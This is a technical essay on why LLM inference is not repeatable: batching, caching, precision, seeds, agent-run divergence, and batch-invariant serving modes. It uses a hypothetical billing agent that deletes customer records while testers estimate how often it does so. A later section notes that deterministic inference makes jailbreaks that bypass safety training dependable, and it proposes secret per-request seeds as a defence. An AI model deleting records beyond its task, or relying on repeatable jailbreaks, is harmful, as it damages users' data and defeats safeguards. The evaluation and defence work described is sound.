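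In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how expert routing changes when the same text runs through inference software and training software. About 10% of routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the two systems' token probabilities, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a model without experts. It fell to 0.00075 when the training system reused the experts recorded during inference, so routing accounted for most of the difference between the two models.

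*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar level of disagreement in a model with 24 such layers, where the two programs sent only 8.0% of tokens to the same experts in every layer. Both comparisons are between different programs, and two batches on one server would probably disagree less often.

In a mixture-of-experts model, requests in the same batch can also affect each other without any rounding error. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes a way to save time by limiting how many tokens each expert processes and dropping the excess. On a server that did this, an expert could drop a token from a large batch that it would have processed in a smaller one.

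**Prompt caching.** Servers cache their calculations for a shared prefix, and reusing them can change how attention divides its sums. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. It needs four blocks for 128 new tokens. If 80 of them are already cached and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, which changes the order of addition.

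*Same Request, Different Answer* found that repeated workloads gave varying outputs once this reuse was switched on. The variation disappeared when the experiment restored the cache to the same state before each run, so the cache was in effect another hidden input. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) describes a related effect. In a 16-bit format, generating text with stored results for earlier tokens produced different text from generating it without them, and the difference was the same every time.

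Branching is especially prone to this. During the original billing run, the server built up its stored results one generated token at a time. When the tester sends the 36-turn prefix again, the server may process it all at once for the first branch and then reuse those results for the other 199. The scores for the first new token may differ across these three situations, even though the tokens before it are identical.

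**Low-precision formats.** The number format determines how much a change in the order of operations affects the result, though it doesn't cause the change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same 32,640 steps in three formats, comparing a batch of one with a batch of 32 in each.

| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | Spacing of numbers just above 1 | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
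| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0 |

The smallest non-zero change in the gap between the top two scores was exactly 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected given that BF16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in complete answers. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the answers to more than 90% of maths problems differed between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On a harder set of 30 problems, the share solved in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so providers have good reason to avoid it.

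### Why a fixed seed does not help

Above temperature zero, fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee repeatable text because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the seed doesn't control the rounding in the probabilities.

Suppose two candidate tokens have scores one unit apart, so that the first has a probability of 73.1%. The sampler picks the first token if its random number is below 0.731 and the second otherwise. A different batch then widens the gap by 0.0625, the smallest non-zero change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in BF16, and the probability rises to 74.3%. With the same seed, a random number of 0.74 now gives the first token instead of the second. About 1.2% of random numbers fall between the old and new boundaries. After 57 such shifts, the chance that the two runs have chosen the same tokens throughout is only about 50%.

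A seeded run can diverge wherever several tokens have substantial probabilities, not only at near-ties, so it may well be harder to repeat than a run at temperature zero. The experiment in which Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers in 12 setups used sampling with fixed seeds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's servers diverged despite fixed seeds, though only at a small number of token positions.

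The average score may be reproducible even when the exact text is not. Yuan and colleagues also sampled each of the 30 hard problems repeatedly in six setups. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, the average score had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 percentage points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute this variation largely to limited precision. But sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 attempts per problem (480 samples) and 1.1 points with 64. The results are therefore compatible with serving conditions having almost no effect on the average score.

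### How far the probabilities move

Comparing finished texts shows only the changes large enough to replace a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities themselves in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They used four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of accelerator chip, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They ran each test question in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions, and repeated each configuration 50 times in BF16 on a single chip. They compared the runs only up to the first point where any of them diverged, so the preceding tokens were identical. For each candidate token, they recorded the standard deviation and range of its probability at temperature 1.

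Most token probabilities hardly changed. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% had a probability range below 0.01%, and roughly 1% had a range that reached 5%. These figures understate the effect because most of the ten tokens have almost no chance of being selected anyway. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, and was about the same size throughout that band.

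The scores behind the probabilities varied by similar amounts at every level, so the difference arises in the conversion from scores to probabilities. With two candidates, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1. The variation therefore mainly affects steps at which the agent could reasonably do either of two things, and has almost no effect where there is one obvious next token, such as the end of a half-written word.

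The four models and four chips gave very similar results, as did four versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' text varies more mainly because those models write longer answers or have more undecided steps. They also suggest that a tester could estimate how prone a model is to this variation from the token probabilities of a single run, without repeating it 50 times.

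The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw a difference of only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. The three studies used different models and measures, so a tester can't safely assume that a quiet server gives more repeatable output than a busy one, or the reverse. *Beyond Reproducibility* ran all its tests on a single chip with English exam questions, and none of its models was large. It predicts more variation when a model is spread over several chips.

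## How one changed token alters a whole agent run

A changed token often just changes the phrasing of a chat answer, but in an agent run it can change a command, because the harness turns the model's text into commands and runs them. A different command gives a different result, which enters the context and influences every later token. It may also leave the sandbox in a different state.

Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query that selects records with the status "active" with one that selects "active" or "pending". The two queries differ by only a few tokens, but on the billing task the second would return more customers. If the agent then deleted the records its query returned, the two runs would have different databases as well as different contexts.

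### Two attempts at the same bug

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split at temperature zero. The agent was working on Django, a Python framework for building websites. It had to add a method to the Paginator class, which divides a long list into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. From token 94, the agent planned to search for the Paginator class in one run and to check Django's source code in the other.

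The two plans mean nearly the same thing, but they led to different first commands. The first run searched only the file `paginator.py`, while the second searched its whole folder. The first run edited the right file but inserted the new method where it broke Python's syntax, so it failed. The second run examined more of the code, found the right place and solved the task.

In this pair, a tiny difference came before opposite outcomes, but that doesn't show that token 94 caused them. The first run might easily have put the method in the right place even after that token. To find out whether the token mattered, a tester would have to continue the run many times from each version and compare the success rates.

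### Sixty thousand coding runs

The Django runs are among the 60,000 trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues collected on the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. They used Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding), and Devstral-2 (a coding model with 123 billion parameters). They ran each model in nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote so that none of the models could have trained on it, and in R2E-Gym, a fuller harness that DeepSWE-preview did train on. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero, ten times at each.

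A run's score is the share of the 500 tasks it solves. Across ten runs with identical settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
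| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature zero didn't reduce the standard deviation in any row. The apparent increases may be due to chance, since ten runs give only a rough estimate. But the runs still weren't fully repeatable, or the standard deviation would have been zero. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 to 15 points lower at temperature zero.

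Results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than the average score does, so a steady benchmark score is weak evidence that any particular run will repeat. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks on a single attempt. The share it solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 points higher, whereas exact repeats would have solved no additional tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that a coding agent's overall score across five full runs of a benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

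The variation also makes small improvements hard to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, the number of runs needed for each agent is about

n = 2 × (2.8 σ / Δ)².

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With the median σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so 36 runs produce 18,000 trajectories per agent. A claimed 2-point gain from one run of each agent could easily be noise.

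### The model or the tools

Runs can vary because of the inference server or because of the environment, such as when a test times out on a busy machine. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing resources and package versions among the things that affect software tests. Bjarnason and colleagues didn't separate the environment's effects from those of inference. That would have required holding one of them fixed, for instance by making inference repeatable or playing back recorded tool results.

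A tool result can't enter the context until the model has finished its first response, so tools can't cause a split before then. The Django runs split during the reasoning before their first command. At temperature zero, the median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B in the same harness, counting from the end of the shared opening prompt. Since a first response usually contains some reasoning and then a command, most splits at tokens 32 or 56 probably came before any tool result too.

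This conclusion requires the opening prompts to be identical, with no date or randomly named folder, for example. It also doesn't show that the tools were harmless, because once rounding has separated two runs, a later difference in the tool results is no longer the first one, even if it could have separated them by itself.

The runs split about as early as the flip rates from single answers would predict. If every token had the same chance of differing, medians of 56 and 32 would correspond to rates of about 1.2% and 2.1% per token. Chu and colleagues measured 0.3% to 1.3% in other models. They compared each run with a fixed reference, whereas here both runs in a pair can deviate, so somewhat higher rates make sense.

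Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, provide evidence about the environment. They used batch-invariant inference at temperature zero, and ran each task three times on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. If everything were deterministic, each task would succeed every time or never, so the share solved in all three runs would equal the average success rate. It was much lower for all three models:

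| Model | Average success rate | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 29.0% | 20.5% |

If inference really was repeatable, the remaining variation must have come from the environment. For instance, a screenshot taken a moment earlier might show a half-loaded window, which would give the model a different input.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested cosmetic changes to the desktop that were irrelevant to the task. When they made these changes in two of the three runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share dropped less, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed. The models were sampling at ordinary temperatures, so this experiment measures the effect of the changes on top of the usual variation.

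Scores for the same work can also vary. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scores agents on how well they speed up existing programs. Regrading the same finished programs produced about a third as much variance as independent runs did. That fraction is very uncertain because there were only three runs to compare.

### How far repeated runs can drift apart

A split can have large effects when a task is long. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 office tasks built around 23 business applications, such as accounting and personnel software. Most of the tasks take more than 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, handling a staff grievance, three times. It scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1, going from passing none of the checks in the first run to completing everything except the work in one application in the last.

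Some models varied less. On a task about an expense claim, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10.

Shi and colleagues reset the applications to the same state before every run and conclude that chance in the environment can't explain the spread. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because a reset fixes the starting state but not how quickly each page loads afterwards. They attribute the spread to sampling, in which small differences at a few decisions send the agent down different paths. So the results illustrate how much such a divergence can matter, but they don't measure how often rounding causes one at temperature zero.

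In another of their cases, one wrong entry affected much of the work that followed. Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a customer record for the company Arcturus Digital. It also entered the name of the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and the accounting software saved her as an individual customer. The agent then attached two invoices and a payment to her record. Later, a report showed both names next to the expected balance of $55,000, and the agent took this as confirmation that its work was correct.

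The check for the customer record was worth only 1 of the task's 33 points, but four later checks that depended on it also failed, which brought the loss to 10 points. The mistake was now in the database as well as the context. If a tester restored a snapshot taken after this step, every branch would start with the wrong customer record.

### The odds of an exact repeat

How likely is it that running the billing task again from the start would reproduce the whole prefix? The experiment with 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman gives a starting point. The commonest 1,000-token answer had a share of 7.8%. If p_i is the share of answer i, the probability that two runs give the same answer is

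Σ_i p_i² ≤ p_max × Σ_i p_i = p_max = 0.078,

because the shares add up to 1. The same limit applies to the probability that a new run matches a particular recorded one, since no answer has a share above 7.8%.

Suppose the billing agent writes 20,000 tokens in its first 36 turns, or 20 stretches of 1,000. If each stretch has at most a 7.8% chance of matching, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 match is at most

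0.078²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻²³,

or about 7 in 10²³. At that rate, no number of attempts that a tester could afford would be enough.

The independence assumption is crude. Serving conditions can persist through a run, so two runs that agree in one stretch are more likely to agree in the next. If one pair of runs in ten had exactly the same batches throughout, and the tools also behaved identically, those pairs would match at any length, so the overall chance of a match would be at least 10%. The 7.8% figure also comes from one model on one server, answering an open-ended question that allows many wordings. An agent writing commands and code often has fewer reasonable choices for the next token.

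Short agent tasks can be much more repeatable. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models at temperature zero on tool-using tasks in Polish. Of 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts, 100 produced identical output throughout. The other 80 pairs diverged, 43 of them at the first step.

Single tool calls are even more stable. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated questions that each require one response containing tool calls. At temperature zero, the grade changed between repeats for only 0.7% to 2.7% of questions, depending on the model and provider. Their measure ignores changes that don't affect the grade, and the test doesn't return tool results to the context, where they could amplify a difference.

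Even with more favourable numbers, exact repetition becomes unlikely over a long run. If each of the 20 stretches matched about 56% of the time, as the Polish pairs did, and we again assume independence, all 20 would match in roughly 8 of every million attempts.

Some testers don't need an exact match, because two runs can word their reasoning differently and still make the same edits. But the billing tester can't count on a rerun to reach the same turn 36, with the same context and files, unless inference is repeatable.

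## Making model inference repeatable

A server gives repeatable answers if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever other requests it is handling. The most direct way is to rewrite the kernels so that the order never depends on the batch. Other methods check the tokens afterwards, or train the model so that it has fewer near-ties between tokens. All of these methods reduce speed or accuracy. Branching doesn't need repeatable inference, but if one of the billing tester's 200 branches deletes customer records, the tester may well want to replay that exact branch.

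### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

To make a model batch-invariant, Thinking Machines Lab had to change normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The kernel assigns each token's list of numbers to one core, which processes it from beginning to end. In a larger batch, each core handles more lists, but the order within each list stays the same. In a very small batch, an ordinary kernel would split the lists between cores, while the batch-invariant kernel leaves some cores idle. The slowdown is tolerable because small batches run quickly anyway.

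For matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. Ordinary software chooses the tile size and hardware instruction to suit the batch, and sometimes splits the sums. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab reports a performance loss of about 20% compared with NVIDIA's own library, with the largest losses in very small batches. *LLM-42* reports a much larger loss, with the lab's kernel peaking at 194 trillion operations per second and NVIDIA's library at 527 trillion on the GPU and matrix shape tested.

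Attention is harder to make repeatable because its sums run over the whole context. While a model is generating text, each request has only one new token but may have tens of thousands of earlier ones, so splitting the sum across cores saves too much time to give up. Suppose the server has stored results for 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel splits the sum into enough pieces to keep the cores busy. If that takes four pieces, each covers 250 tokens. On a busier server, two pieces of 500 might be enough, which changes the grouping of the additions.

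The remedy is to fix the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. The boundaries after tokens 256, 512 and 768 stay in place as the context grows. The kernel also has to treat cached and new tokens alike, so the server writes the new tokens' results into the cache before attention begins. Then 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones form the same four blocks of 32 as 128 new tokens would.

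These kernels made all 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman identical. Thinking Machines Lab timed the kernels on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by requesting 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a single GPU. The ordinary server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, still 62% longer than the ordinary server.

### What the deterministic modes cost

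Two widely used open-source inference servers, SGLang and vLLM, now have deterministic modes based on this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced SGLang's mode in September 2025. This mode also required a change to how SGLang splits long prompts, which it processes in chunks of at most 8,192 tokens. If two 6,000-token prompts arrive together, the first chunk normally contains all of one and 2,192 tokens of the other, so where the second prompt is cut depends on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, the server cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

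In one of LMSYS's tests, 50 trials with prompts that shared a long prefix produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode's average slowdown was 34% with the two faster attention kernels. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At launch, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page, still describes that server's mode as a beta. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel accelerators, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page for Huawei's Ascend chips adds three product lines. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and many from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, so mixture-of-experts models are no longer out of reach.

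In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both modes against the same servers with ordinary settings and built a faster alternative. They argue that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because of the software that chooses among them. For example, a server may use the number of tokens in the batch to determine how many pieces to split attention into. Detent finds the few values through which the batch influences these choices and fixes them before the server starts. For Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, it fixed three values for attention and three for adding up results across the GPUs.

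The table compares the time each deterministic mode takes with the time the same server takes in normal mode. The larger models are Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

| Deterministic mode | Measured by | Test | Time, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with the first batch-invariant kernels, improved | Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.6 |
| SGLang, at launch | LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.24–1.55 |
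| SGLang, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, one GPU | 1.39–1.49 |
| SGLang, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Larger models, four GPUs | 1.59–6.34 |
| vLLM, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Larger models, four GPUs | 2.83–10.3 |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | Larger models, four GPUs | 1.01–1.22 |

The highest figures exaggerate the slowdown of the kernels themselves, because requests in those tests arrived faster than the slowed server could answer them and the queue kept growing. When Xin and colleagues matched the load to what each server could handle, each deterministic mode still took at least twice as long as Detent on one of the workloads.

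Detent also has drawbacks. Somebody has to describe the server's choice of kernels in a special language, and tuning takes 10 to 20 minutes for each kind of traffic. If the traffic changes, the fixed settings may be a poor fit. In the worst case, inference on lengthy documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for chat as with settings tuned for those documents.

Neither load nor deterministic mode seems to make the answers worse. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load. In normal mode, SGLang's text changed with load on 790 of the problems and its final answer changed on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In deterministic mode, the text never changed and the accuracy was 93.6%.

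At least one laboratory has built such kernels for its own models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole path from training to inference. For attention, one kernel computes each sequence on a single core. When too few sequences remain to occupy the whole GPU, a second kernel spreads a sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek describes the resulting overhead in text generation as negligible but gives no figure. It also claims that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the ordinary sum-splitting method in most major cases.

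Laboratories probably want repeatable inference more for training than for testing. In reinforcement learning, an inference server generates the attempts and separate training software recomputes the probability of each token. If the two round differently, the software trains a slightly different model from the one that produced the attempts. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through a run with this mismatch. Making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction. Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a small model, whose reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. With matching arithmetic, the same training recipe reached 0.843.

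### Checking the tokens afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In an example from *LLM-42* with 11 simultaneous requests, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415.

*LLM-42* generates tokens at full speed, then checks them only for requests that have checking enabled. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so a check that always processes the same number of tokens gives the same result regardless of what else the server is running.

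Suppose the system checks four tokens at a time:

1. The server reads the prompt without mixing it with other users' prompts, which makes the first output token repeatable.
2. It generates the next three tokens in the ordinary way, in a batch with other requests.
3. The model then processes all four tokens in one pass of fixed shape and computes which token should follow each of them. This gives a reference value for the second, third and fourth tokens, and a new fifth token.
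4. If the three generated tokens match their reference values, the server keeps them and adds the fifth.
5. If the third token doesn't match, the server keeps the second, replaces the third with the reference value and discards the fourth. Generation resumes from there.

The server also overwrites its stored results for those tokens with the ones from the check. Otherwise, small rounding differences from the fast pass could change a later token even if all the earlier tokens had matched.

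Checking is fast because a model can process many known tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. The system checks 32 or 64 tokens from each of several requests together. Longer stretches take less time per token to check, but each mismatch wastes more work. In tests where all requests were available from the start and all needed deterministic answers, the server regenerated at most 11% of its tokens. With 12 requests arriving per second and 2% of them deterministic, the median response time was 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 in normal mode and 4.64 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

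Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and got less favorable results. With 2% of requests deterministic, LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's, even though Detent made every request deterministic. With all requests deterministic, LLM-42 took four to five times as long as Detent. Xin and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but their version of LLM-42 ran within 1.1% of the original's speed in this kind of test. LLM-42 was slightly faster than Detent at processing long documents in bulk when at most 20% of requests were deterministic.

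LLM-42 can't reuse stored results for a shared prefix, either between turns or between requests, which is a more serious drawback for agents. The billing tester's 200 four-turn endings involve 800 model calls, and the server would have to reprocess the whole history for each one.

A related approach fixes the shape of the batch without changing the kernels. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, describes two such systems. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then generates text in batches of a constant shape. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the calculation for a protected request so that other requests in the batch don't affect its result.

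Checking every token is also unnecessary if the risky ones are easy to spot. MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, checks a token only when the two best candidates have close scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that checking 18.6% of steps this way was enough to make whole answers from Llama-3.1-8B repeatable.

### Training the model to have fewer near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. If the best token always won by a wide margin, rounding could never change the choice. They therefore added a penalty for narrow margins to the usual training objective:

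L = L_CE + λ × max(0, m − g)

L_CE is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct next token. The variable g is the gap between the two highest scores, m is the target margin, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With m = 1.5 and λ = 1, a gap of 0.25 adds 1.25 to the loss and a gap of 2 adds nothing.

To choose m, they measured how much batching changed the gap and found the value Q that only 0.1% of the changes exceeded. They set m to 2Q so that the best token would stay ahead even if its score fell by Q and its rival's rose by Q.

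They tested this by training a model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the share of answers that changed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 from 53.8% to 38.1%. The number of changed tokens fell by 35%, from 197 to 128. But the model trained with the penalty also solved fewer problems, 33.1% compared with 35.9% without it.

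The penalty made flips rarer, but the remaining ones were no harder to trigger and still happened at a median gap of 0.125. Training with the penalty only discourages narrow gaps and doesn't change the server's rounding. The benefit didn't extend to programming problems, and the largest model trained had about half a billion parameters.

A 35% reduction helps very little in a long agent run. If rounding would otherwise change 96 of the 20,000 tokens that the billing agent writes before turn 37, it would still change about 62, and the first change is enough to make the run diverge. The method is also unsuitable for estimating how often an existing agent deletes records, because retraining changes the model's probabilities.

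### What the guarantee covers

Xin and colleagues write the output of a request as a function:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed, M is the model's weights and code, and D is the deployment, which includes the server software and the type and number of GPUs. T holds the values that Detent fixes in advance. B is everything about the batch, such as the other requests and how much of the prompt is already in the cache. Inference is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y, but y may still change if any of the other terms changes.

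To regenerate a branch later, a tester has to record the weights, the software version and its settings, and the hardware, along with the prompt and the seed, and match them all when rerunning it. A difference in settings alone can change the output. Xin and colleagues tuned Detent separately for light and heavy loads, and some of its text differed between the two because the light-load settings split the attention sums.

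The number of GPUs matters because each one computes part of a sum. At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs. Two partial results give the same rounded total in either order, but with four GPUs the total can depend on how the additions are grouped. vLLM now always adds the GPUs' results in the same order, except for arrays of certain sizes, which none of its tested models use. But this makes results repeatable only for a given number of GPUs, and *BlockLock* likewise treats each GPU type and each GPU count as a separate deployment.

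Zhang and colleagues get the same result on different numbers of GPUs by fixing the whole tree of additions in advance. For example, when adding 1000, 4, 4 and 4, a single GPU has to add the pairs first, as two GPUs would, and both get 1010 after rounding to three significant digits. Detent doesn't include such kernels, so its outputs match only when the number of GPUs stays the same.

Some things can break the guarantee even on an unchanged server:

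- **Other users' sampling settings.** Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's seeded sampling with one neighbouring request that used different settings, either temperature zero or a limit on which tokens the sampler could choose. The output changed in all 20 such tests. It stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature alone. If the billing tester's branches run on a shared server, a colleague's request at temperature zero could therefore change them.

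- **Scaling across the batch.** Some servers save time by rounding intermediate results to 8 bits, after dividing them by a scale that suits the largest value. If they choose one scale for the whole batch, a large value in one request changes the rounding in all the others. No fixed order of addition prevents this.

- **New kernels.** Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined GPU kernels written by AI agents, which optimise mainly for speed. Of 83 published kernels to which the property applied, 19 were not batch-invariant. Adding a check during the writing process raised the share that passed from 67.6% to 91.9%, and kept most of the speed gain.

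Even a supported mode can have faults. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that generates an answer in two ways at temperature zero. In one, the model processes one token at a time. In the other, a smaller model proposes tokens and the main model checks them in groups of four. The answers should be identical with batch invariance switched on, but the test sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs while passing on other hardware. So it makes sense to send the same request many times under different loads on the actual machine before relying on the guarantee.

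### Whether determinism hides what a tester should measure

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making inference repeatable. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and they argue that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides the information an evaluation should collect. They report that tests with a single deterministic answer underestimate both what models can do and how often they fail. Rare dangerous outputs, such as successful attempts to bypass a model's safety training, appear only when a tester samples many times and varies the prompt.

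This is a good argument against judging an agent by one run at temperature zero, since exact repeats of that run give no new information. But batch invariance also works with nonzero temperatures and multiple samples. Both SGLang and vLLM accept a temperature and a seed in their deterministic modes.

SGLang's method shows how sampling can be random and repeatable at once. For each candidate token i, the server uses the seed to compute a pseudo-random number u_i between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest value of

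z_i / T − ln(−ln u_i),

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. Over many seeds, each token wins exactly as often as the usual formula for sampling requires. With two candidates whose scores are 2 and 1, the first wins for about 73% of seeds at temperature 1. For any one seed, the same token wins every time.

The billing tester can therefore run 200 branches, each with a different recorded seed, and the branches will vary as they would with ordinary sampling. If branches 17 and 142 delete records, the tester can regenerate the model's output in both exactly, provided the tools return the same results. Xin and colleagues tested this repeatability with Detent on single answers to maths problems. All 512 answers sampled at temperature 1 were bit-for-bit identical when rerun in different batches.

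Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, in which every run gives the same output, from distributional reproducibility, in which the frequencies of different outputs stay the same. They prefer the second as a goal, with variation coming from the model's uncertainty rather than from uncontrolled rounding. Batch-invariant sampling with many seeds fits that goal fairly well. The remaining disagreement is mostly about defaults and overhead. *LLM-42* cites their paper in arguing that users should choose whether each request is deterministic, since creative work benefits from variety while audits and regression tests need exact repeats.

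The objection is partly right at temperature zero, where an ordinary server's outputs vary only because of differences between batches. With batch-invariant kernels, all 200 billing branches would be identical, so the measured deletion rate would be either 0% or 100%. If the original agent ran on an ordinary server, its true rate could be anywhere in between, and the tester would have to run the branches under ordinary serving conditions to estimate it.

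Joshi and colleagues also point out that determinism makes an exploit dependable. An attacker whose prompt bypasses a model's safety training once could expect it to work every time. A provider can avoid this by drawing a new, secret seed for each customer request, while its testers use recorded seeds. The prompt would then no longer work reliably, though the attacker could keep trying it.

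## What a transcript leaves out when the model is behind an API

Branching works without deterministic inference only if the tester can give the model exactly the tokens it would have received at that point in the original run. A tester who runs the model on their own server can save those tokens. But many commercial models are available only through an API, which lets a program send requests to the provider's servers. The billing agent's harness sends a list of messages, the provider converts it to tokens, and the harness gets back text and structured tool calls. The tester's log can therefore lack part of what the model received. Some gaps make an exact restart impossible, some only change the probabilities of the continuations, and some do neither.

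### Text and tokens

A tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens, always splits a given text in the same standard way. A model generates its tokens one at a time and can arrive at the same text by a different split. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a model writes "Hello" as token 3 ("Hel") followed by token 7 ("lo"). A text log keeps only the word, and the tokenizer encodes the whole word as token 4:

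3, 7 → "Hello" → 4

When the log is re-encoded, the model may continue from different tokens than the ones it generated. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model might generate as "H" and "AVING" but the tokenizer splits into "HAV" and "ING".

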